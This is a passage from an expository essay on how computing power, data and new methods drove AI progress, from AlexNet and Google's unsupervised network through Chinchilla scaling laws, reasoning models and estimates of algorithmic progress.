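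Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google made the argument more general in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). (Norvig and Pereira's work on statistics and language went against Chomsky.) The paper compared the Brown Corpus, a million words of English that linguists had long used, with a trillion words that Google had gathered from the web. The web text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but the three thought its size more than made up for this. They advised researchers to use the data they could get "rather than hoping for annotated data that isn't available".

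This is partly an argument for computing power, since reading a billion words takes a program about a thousand times as many operations as reading a million. But on this view, machines did badly because they hadn't seen enough examples, and a faster computer with nothing more to read would not have helped.

### A plain network on a graphics card

Networks with many layers had a bad reputation because they were hard to train. Researchers trained them by *back-propagation*, which works backwards through the layers from the error at the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. At every layer the calculation multiplies the correction by the slope of the units' response. For one common kind of unit, the slope is never more than 0.25. After eight layers this factor alone can shrink a correction to 0.25^8, or about 1/65,000, of its original size, so the early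 layers hardly learn anything.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether such networks really fail or just need more training time. They used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their networks were plain, with no shared weights and no special design for pictures. Before each pass through the training set, they slightly rotated, stretched and warped every digit, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice.

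They trained on a graphics card, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Graphics cards were made for video games, but since 2007 the manufacturer Nvidia had let people program its cards for other purposes in something like an ordinary programming language. The card ran the training about 40 times faster than a normal processor. The best network had 12 million weights and took nearly five days to train. Without the card, it would have taken more than six months.

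The network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, and its second guess was right for 30 of those. The best earlier method, which was more complicated, got 39 wrong. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but added that the future would belong to methods that combined both.

A difference of four digits could easily be luck. It is more impressive that an old, plain method equalled the best specialised ones after five days of training on a graphics card made for games. But the result also depended on an idea taken from earlier work, distorting the digits, without which a network with 12 million weights could have more or less memorised the training set. Reading digits was also nearly a solved problem already, so the result left open whether the same approach would work on ordinary photographs.

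### Google's 16,000 processor cores

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, followed something like Halevy's advice on a huge scale. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled pictures, each from a different YouTube video. The network reduced each picture to a limited set of features and rebuilt the picture from them, and training adjusted the weights to make the copy more accurate. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total, equivalent to about 130 years on a single core.

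The network was too big for one machine, so the group split each copy across 169 machines. Five copies trained on different parts of the data and shared their weights through central servers, without waiting for each other. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes the software that made this possible.

The network was trained on pictures that were not labelled as containing faces or cats. After training, one unit responded mainly to faces. Its response correctly indicated whether a picture contained a face 81.7 per cent of the time, on a test where answering "no" every time would score 64.8 per cent. Another unit responded to cats and became famous, although it scored only about 75 per cent on a similar test.

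Le and colleagues also ran simpler learning methods on the same 1,000 machines for three days, and none scored above 72.5 per cent on faces. So with the same computing power, the network's design added about nine points.

They then trained the network further on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people had sorted into categories. They measured how often its first answer was right, and also tested a version that had not been trained on the unlabelled pictures.

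| Number of categories | Best earlier result | Labelled pictures only | Unlabelled pictures first |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 22,000 | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

Guessing among 22,000 categories would be right less than 0.005 per cent of the time, so 15.8 per cent is a real achievement. But the network made about two thirds of its improvement over the earlier result without any unlabelled pictures. With 10,000 categories, by contrast, it beat the earlier result only if it had first been trained on the unlabelled pictures. Le and colleagues suspected that small networks and slow training had kept others from getting this far, and noted that the human visual cortex is about a million times larger than their network.

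### AlexNet

The result that changed the field came from a much smaller project at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network now called AlexNet, which the three researchers entered in that year's ImageNet contest. Programs had 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to learn from, and could give five answers for each new photograph. They were marked wrong on a photograph if none of the five was the right category.

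AlexNet has eight layers with adjustable weights. The first five are *convolutional*, meaning that they use the same weights at every position in the picture. The first layer has 96 detectors, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 points in three colours, so it needs about 35,000 weights. It applies these detectors at 3,025 positions and would need 105 million weights if each position had its own. The last three layers connect each of their units to every unit in the layer before and hold most of the network's 60 million weights.

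Krizhevsky trained the network on two graphics cards in five to six days. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, whose program relied on hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger set of pictures. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, so it would have won easily on its own.

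The paper gives mixed support to the view that slow hardware was holding machines back. The group expected its results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". In its experiments, a second graphics card made room for twice as many detectors in each convolutional layer, which lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. But a formula that made neighbouring detectors compete with each other lowered it by the same amount, and needed no extra card.

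The Toronto and Google networks can be compared more directly on the ImageNet collection with about 10,000 categories. A version of the Toronto network gave the right first answer 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 19.2 per cent for the Google network, though the two groups divided the pictures differently. The Toronto group got its much better result with two graphics cards and a design better suited to the task, while Google used 16,000 cores.

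### Which parts were new?

Many of the ideas in AlexNet were old. Kunihiko Fukushima described a network with a similar layout in 1980, back-propagation became popular in the mid-1980s, and Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989.

One newer part was the *rectified linear unit*, which Vinod Nair and Hinton had recommended in 2010. It passes on positive inputs unchanged and otherwise gives 0. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so corrections don't shrink each time they pass through an active unit. In a small test, a network with these units learned six times as fast as one with the usual kind, the same gain as from a computer six times faster. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without these units.

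Another was *dropout*, which the Toronto group had just invented. A network with 60 million weights can memorise peculiarities of its training pictures that don't help with new ones. For each training picture, dropout switches off a random half of the units in two of the layers, so that no unit can depend on particular others being there. The resulting network works better on new pictures, but training takes about twice as many steps, and the extra computation would have made dropout less attractive on a slower computer.

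Such a large collection of labelled pictures was also new. Until shortly before, researchers had worked with tens of thousands. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published ImageNet in 2009. They paid people on the internet to label the pictures, and the collection grew to 15 million. Halevy and colleagues had advised others not to wait for this kind of annotated data.

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that many researchers, disappointed by deep networks in the 1980s, had concluded that these were too difficult to train, when they really needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". But in the epilogue they called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. They also recalled that a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun because it used neural networks and so gave no insight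 into how to design a vision system, an objection similar to Chomsky's.

### Had slow computers been the obstacle?

AlexNet's size makes it possible to check this. It takes about 1.4 billion operations to classify one picture, and working out the corrections takes roughly twice as many again. Krizhevsky ran through the 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times:

1.4 × 10^9 operations × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 pictures × 90 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

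Sequoia could have done that much arithmetic in about half a minute. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, ran at about 10^12 FLOP/s and would have needed five or six days, about as long as Krizhevsky's two cards. In practice both supercomputers would have taken longer, because dividing the work among thousands of processors is hard. So the necessary speed had existed for fifteen years, but nobody would have lent a machine like that to a graduate student with an unfashionable idea, let alone for the dozens of attempts it takes to get a design right. This supports Moravec's view that AI had to wait for computers its researchers could afford.

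AlexNet also helps in assessing McCarthy's claim that computers about thirty years old would have been fast enough. The Cray X-MP of 1982 could do at most about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s. It could have run the finished network at a few seconds per picture, but training it would have taken more than thirty years. McCarthy's claim therefore holds for running AlexNet with the weights already supplied, but not for finding those weights by this kind of training.

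Computing power kept getting cheaper after AlexNet. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a network of the same type and size as Google's in a couple of days on three machines with four graphics cards each. With 16 machines, they could train one with 11 billion weights. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented this as a way for institutions without much money to join in.

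Some of that saving came from ideas about how to use the hardware. Coates and colleagues estimated that sending the weights of a fairly large network over an ordinary cable takes at least eight seconds, while a card can work out the corrections for a picture in milliseconds, so they bought much faster connections. Their first program ran each card at less than a third of its full speed. They then rearranged the network so that blocks of units took input from the same patch of the picture, which more than doubled the arithmetic the same cards did per second.

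So a lack of affordable computing power had clearly held back machine vision. More computing power made larger networks possible, and these made fewer mistakes. But Google's experience shows that a huge amount of hardware can achieve little with a less suitable design, and neither group would have got far on ImageNet without the labelled pictures.

### "Seeing, listening and thinking"

Markoff's article in the *New York Times* of November 2012 shows how people outside the field heard about these results. It gives most space to a contest run by the drug company Merck and doesn't mention AlexNet's victory. In Merck's contest, Hinton's students had to predict which molecules would make effective drugs. They entered at the last minute, with no specific knowledge of how the molecules work, and won.

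The Merck result isn't a very good example of Hinton's advice to make the networks bigger and faster. The students had relatively little data, and the organiser was surprised that a neural network could win without more. Markoff also overstated Google's hardware, reporting that it had used 16,000 computers when it had used 16,000 cores in 1,000 computers.

The other examples involved recognising images and speech. A Swiss program identified 99.46 per cent of the German traffic signs in a set of pictures, while people averaged 98.84 per cent. At a conference in Tianjin, Microsoft's Richard Rashid gave a talk in English while a computer transcribed his words, translated them into Mandarin and spoke them in an imitation of his voice. The audience was stunned, though the software still got one word in seven or eight wrong.

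Markoff wrote that the advances had excited researchers whose software performs activities like "seeing, listening and thinking". The networks had made real progress on seeing and listening. Marcus objected within days that this left out most of what thinking requires, and the experiments give little reason to disagree with him.

AlexNet's five guesses for a photograph of a leopard, for example, were all kinds of cat. Even the wrong guesses were sensible, which means the network had learned something general about how cats look. But a program could win the ImageNet contest without representing any relation that doesn't depend on looks, such as Marcus's example of siblings. The test photographs also came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the contest rewarded networks for recognising new examples of familiar things. It didn't test whether a network could apply a rule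 to something quite unlike its training examples.

The results didn't support the critics either, because a task that doesn't require reasoning can't show that a network is unable to reason. Hinton's advice to make the networks bigger had worked for pictures, but nobody knew yet whether it would work for anything else.

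## What happened when computing power was multiplied?

After 2012, companies followed Hinton's advice and made neural networks bigger. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025, and in September 2026 its training run was still the largest Epoch knew of.

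Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reaches the same figure from the speed of Krizhevsky's two graphics cards and the training time, assuming the cards ran at a third of their top speed. Training compute grew about a billionfold in less than thirteen years.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 1 |
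| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 600,000 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 40 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 billion |

The figure for Grok 4 is much less certain than the one for AlexNet, because Epoch AI had to rely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Epoch labels the estimates in its database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Even if the Grok 4 figure were 30 times too high, computing power would still have grown at least 30 millionfold. Companies may also have trained larger models since Grok 4 without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their size.

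### Where did the billion come from?

Computers had long doubled in speed about every two years. Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute that surveys the field every year, reported that the performance of AI chips grew at a similar pace, 43 per cent a year. At that pace, speed would have doubled a little over six times between AlexNet and Grok 4, making chips about 80 times faster. Even a hundredfold gain would leave a factor of ten million to explain.

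Krizhevsky's two cards ran for about five and a half days, or 264 card-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on H100s, which are Nvidia chips for data centres. That is about 930,000 times as many hours. The total arithmetic grew about a billionfold, so each H100 must have done roughly 1,100 times as much per hour as one of Krizhevsky's cards.

On ordinary 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, an H100 is only about 40 times as fast as Krizhevsky's card. Another factor of 15 comes from circuits that Nvidia designed for neural networks. They multiply grids of numbers at once and use 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three digits. This rounding does little harm because training consists of small corrections that are imprecise anyway. Together, the two factors make the H100 about 600 times as fast. The remaining difference may be because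 xAI kept its chips busier, or because the estimates are slightly off.

The factor of 930,000 came from using more chips for longer. If xAI used 100,000 chips, the run took about a hundred days. That would be 50,000 times as many chips as Krizhevsky had, running for nearly 20 times as long. Krizhevsky's cards cost about a thousand dollars, while Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. The largest AI supercomputers now use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

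Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018 in the computing power used for training. Each year, chips got about 1.4 times faster, companies used about 1.7 times as many of them, and training lasted about 1.5 times as long. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the doublings in computing power.

### Forecasts based on chip prices

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on how much computing a fixed sum would buy. If that amount had doubled every year, as Kurzweil estimated, it would have grown about 7,000-fold between AlexNet and Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown more slowly than that since 2023, at 49 per cent a year, while the cost of training the leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year. The product of these two rates is about five, which matches the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute for leading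 language models since 2020.

A forecast of computing power based on chip prices alone would have been far too low for the largest training runs, because it leaves out how much people are willing to spend. In 2012 nobody would have paid $490 million to train a neural network, since there was little evidence that a bigger one would be worth it. Better methods supplied some of that evidence, so the growth in computing power was partly a result of new ideas.

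Spending can't keep growing like this, though. Another 930,000-fold increase in chip-hours would cost about $450 trillion at the same prices, several times the world's annual economic output.

OpenAI (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. Soon afterwards, Carey (2018), writing for AI Impacts, argued that experiments growing at the rate OpenAI reported would quickly become unaffordable. He was right that this rate would not last. If it had continued until Grok 4, training compute would have grown about 35 trillionfold instead of a billionfold.

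Epoch AI found that growth in the training compute of the largest models slowed to about fourfold a year around 2018. Epoch suggests, without much confidence, that growth had been faster before then because researchers were using up a computing overhang, as their experiments had been small compared with the machines already available. The earlier history fits this explanation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's Law, and about every six months after that.

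### Scaling laws

Companies were willing to spend so much partly because they could forecast some of the results. The forecasts concern *language models*, which are neural networks that predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model writes by choosing a likely next token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Nobody has to label the training text, because the text already contains the correct next token at each point.

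The *loss* measures how bad a model's predictions are. For each token in a text, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. Researchers average this over a large amount of text. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, and 10.4 if it gives 32,000 possible tokens equal probability.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls along smooth curves as the model, its training text or its compute grows. Some of these curves held across a more than ten-millionfold increase. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. Kaplan's team advised using most of the extra compute to enlarge the model. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

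Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that when the size doubles, the text should double too. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, but about four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

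According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team had judged its models too early in their training, which made large models with little training look better than they were. A difference in how the two teams counted weights also contributed. Companies had therefore wasted a good deal of computing power, which could have produced better models if they had known how to divide it between model size and training.

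Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because even a perfect predictor can't be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

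For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28  
= 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes about six operations for each weight and token, so a hundred times the compute allows ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

A hundredfold increase in compute that lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81 raises the typical probability given to the right token from about 14 per cent to about 16 per cent. The part of the loss above 1.69 halves with each hundredfold increase, so each increase gains only half as much as the one before.

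Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* against 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs. The published constants didn't fit these points, partly because of rounding. The computer files behind Hoffmann's paper give b as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 makes the third term about 13 per cent too large for a typical amount of text. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too soon, because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up.

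| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Loss of Chinchilla | Loss at 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

With the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.12. Hoffmann's original fit had implied that about 70 tokens per weight was best, but his team's other methods gave about 20, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The corrected fit also gives about 20. The constants are less precise than their digits suggest, since the uncertainty in B is more than half its value.

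*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its practical advice still held. The exact formula is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative formula that mostly predicts better, and in one test far outside the fitted data, Chinchilla's formula had about six times as much error. Companies also often ignore the ratio of 20 on purpose and train a smaller model on more text, because a small model is cheaper to run once millions of people are using it.

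Like Kurzweil's curves, these formulas only describe past results, but researchers can test a formula with little computing power by fitting it to small models and checking how well it predicts a larger model's results.

### A lower loss and new abilities

A model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do. Suppose that predicting one token in 10,000 requires working out which of two things a pronoun refers to, as in the question about the trophy and the suitcase. The model's loss on that token is 0.69 if it gives each answer a probability of one half, and 0 if it gives the right answer a probability of 1. Learning to answer such questions perfectly would therefore lower its average loss by only about 0.00007, which is far too little to notice on a scaling curve.

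Smooth progress can also produce sudden jumps in performance. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will succeed in about a third of its attempts. Tom Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, saw something like this in arithmetic. A version with 13 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10 per cent of the time, while the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80 per cent of the time.

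The formulas also apply only to text that resembles the training text. Marcus's network for copying binary numbers would have almost no loss on even numbers, and a curve would fit those results very well, but the network gets odd numbers wrong. If abstract thought means applying a rule beyond the examples it was learned from, a falling loss on familiar kinds of text can't establish that a model does this.

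### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that this helps for a while, but general methods that can use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually do much better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Deep Blue won at chess by searching through huge numbers of positions, while many researchers had been trying to program human understanding of the game.

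Sutton's argument is close to the 2012 claim that computing power is sufficient in practice, but he could support it with several more years of results. He also wanted researchers to stop building their theories of how people think into their systems, which was nearly the opposite of what Marcus had recommended for years.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in an essay, "A Better Lesson". Sutton had counted convolutional networks as a success for learning, but Brooks pointed out that people had designed them and built in the assumption that an object looks the same anywhere in a picture. He also objected that such networks need far more examples than a child does, and that Moore's Law was slowing down.

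Another difficulty is that Sutton chose his examples with hindsight. Trying every possible program is as general as a method can be, and it can use any amount of computing power, but it is hopeless in practice. The lesson is useful advice against relying too much on human knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone choose among general methods, and choosing well took a lot of insight.

Gwern Branwen, the essayist who had written about the travelling salesman problem, went further in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020). He was responding to GPT-3, which had almost the same design as its predecessor GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training, though nobody had programmed it to do this. Branwen proposed that once researchers have a design that keeps improving with size, they can simply train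 larger versions, and more sophisticated abilities will appear because they help the model predict its data.

He argued that a model first lowers its loss by learning spelling and common phrases, then grammar, then which subjects go together. More and more of the remaining errors then come where a person would have to think. For example, to predict what comes after "the smallest prime number above 90 is", a model has to know or work out that the answer is 97.

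Branwen's view is very close to the claim that hardware alone is enough, which it was hard to find anyone defending in 2012. He still thought one good design and a great deal of text were needed, but he expected few further ideas to be.

His argument explains why predicting text might lead to reasoning, and GPT-3 was decent evidence for it. But a model can also lower its loss by using extra weights to memorise song lyrics and birthdays, without getting any better at reasoning. The scaling formula doesn't distinguish between these two causes of lower loss. Marcus objected in 2022 that scaling laws may stop holding, much as Allen and Greaves had objected to Kurzweil's law.

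The supply of text is another problem. By Hoffmann's rule, each hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text. Two such increases from Chinchilla would take 140 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text. A third increase would take 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly five times that estimate.

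### Learning to reason step by step

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first *reasoning models*, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Companies first train such a model to predict text, which they call *pre-training*. They then train it further, in *post-training*, relying heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

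Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times and a program checks the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely next time. If the model has a one in ten chance of solving the problem on each attempt, at least one of the 16 will succeed about 81 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a million, the model will almost never produce a correct attempt to learn from. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pre-training to make success likely enough, which is one reason it didn't replace pre-training.

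It also needs a way to check the answers. That is easy for many problems in mathematics and programming, but nobody can write a program that reliably marks new explanations of dark matter. Deutsch's objection about judging creative work still applies to such explanations, but it turned out not to apply to many useful problems, and models could practise on those.

Reasoning models also use more *inference-time compute*, the arithmetic done to answer a question after training. A simple model does about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token it writes. With 100 billion weights, an answer of 100 tokens takes about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, and one with 10,000 tokens of working takes a hundred times as much.

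OpenAI tested this on a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. When o1 made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, it reached 83 per cent. With 1,000 attempts and another program to pick the best, it reached 93 per cent. So the new training made by far the largest difference, and the average gain from each extra attempt shrank as the number of attempts grew.

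Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Epoch's explanation is that companies had been using about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's example, a company that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million by using better post-training techniques for the same $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

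This counts against using training compute as the measure of progress, since GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. But the comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so it was probably using more computing power to discover which methods worked. Goertzel made a similar argument, that faster machines help researchers find ideas.

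The saving also has a limit. Epoch cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts with 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training would catch up in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI doesn't publish the figures needed to check this.

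### Diminishing returns

Grok 4 shows that by 2025 a very large training run did not guarantee a markedly better model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. The company had at least increased the amount of reinforcement learning, and said it used ten times as much compute on this stage as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

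According to Epoch, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Either extra pre-training had temporarily stopped being worthwhile, or reasoning training was so worthwhile that companies put their limited compute there first. Epoch favours the second explanation. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who analyse the chip industry, also attribute major recent gains to more reinforcement learning, but they had predicted this since the previous June and may have been inclined to see it.

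Progress overall has not slowed. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The points have no natural meaning, so nobody can say how large a gain in intelligence 14 points represents. But the difference suggests that continuing the older approach would have produced slower progress.

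Steady gains on this index have nevertheless come with exponential growth in computing power, and that growth is getting harder to sustain. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of it since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Chips and methods keep improving, so a company that starts later can overtake one still finishing an old run. Epoch AI expects the leading models to reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

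The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in the leading training runs. Companies can make up some of the difference by using chips more efficiently. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025. Once their share stops rising, faster growth would require building chips and data centres faster, and Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

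## How much of the later progress came from computing power, and how much from ideas?

While training compute grew a billionfold, researchers also changed how they designed networks, chose training text and adjusted weights. They usually compare the two contributions by estimating how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement as a new idea. A method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 10. This measure works well for small improvements to a known method, but much less well for ideas that make something possible for the first time or whose value depends on the size of the computer.

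### A 1989 network with 2022 methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, who had written about the photograph of Obama and the scale, retrained the network that LeCun and his colleagues had used to read handwritten digits in 1989. It has only 9,760 weights. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original digits seem to be lost, so he used similar ones from MNIST. LeCun's network misclassified 102 of 2,007 test digits, and Karpathy's copy misclassified 82.

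Karpathy then added methods that researchers had developed since, without making the network any larger. A different measure of error and a better rule for adjusting the weights cut the mistakes to 72. Shifting the training pictures by up to one pixel in each direction cut them to 43, and adding dropout and rectified linear units cut them to 32. The new version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken the old workstation nearly 12 days. So a computer from 1989 could have made about 60 per cent fewer mistakes using the later methods.

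He also tried giving the network about seven times as many training digits.

| Test digits misread | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Later methods | 32 | 24 |

The later methods and the extra digits together removed 58 mistakes. If the methods are added first, they remove 50 and the digits remove the other 8. If the digits are added first, they remove 28 and the methods remove the other 30. The methods' share of the credit is therefore 86 or 52 per cent, depending on the order, because some mistakes would have disappeared with either improvement. It is common to average over the possible orders, which gives the methods 69 per cent. Such averages are called *Shapley values* and come from the theory of how partners should share the proceeds of working together. They are a fair way to share credit, but they don't show which improvement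 fixed a mistake that either could have fixed.

The extra digits also required more computing. Karpathy ran through them 100 times, which would have taken the 1989 workstation about three months. He thought that improving the network much further would take a larger network, and so a faster computer. He also knew which ideas had worked, because other people had spent 33 years finding them with much faster machines than LeCun's.

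### Statistics from 231 language models

Rerunning the history of large language models would be expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used statistics in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard collections of text. They assumed that each year's improvements in methods make a model perform as if it were a fixed percentage larger and had trained on a fixed percentage more text. They then used Hoffmann's scaling formula to estimate the percentages that best fitted the results.

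"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. Between 2014 and 2023 these savings compounded to a factor of about 22,000, while the compute that companies used grew about a millionfold. A million is about 20 doublings and 22,000 is a little over 14, so computing power supplied about 58 per cent of the combined doublings.

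Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to estimate that 60 to 95 per cent of the progress came from greater scale. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, 81 per cent of the improvement came from a larger model and more text, and 19 per cent from using them more efficiently.

The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the collection showed a saving that large, because nobody in 2014 had trained a model with anything like the compute of 2023. Compute and methods also improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The calculation also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods in a given year. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make progress look up to nine times faster than it was. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially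 quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

The study is still decent evidence that both compute and methods mattered a great deal. But it covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it leaves out one of the clearest cases of a new method producing a large gain.

### Ideas that are worth more on bigger computers

The biggest change of method in those years was the *transformer*, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The leading design before it, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-size set of numbers. It can link a pronoun to a noun 500 tokens earlier only if the summary still contains the noun. A transformer has direct access to every earlier token in its input and can calculate how much each one matters for the next prediction. OpenAI built all its GPT models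 on this design.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks with and without particular improvements to see how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from an LSTM to a transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but a network with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even with generous allowances for better text and other things they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, far short of 22,000.

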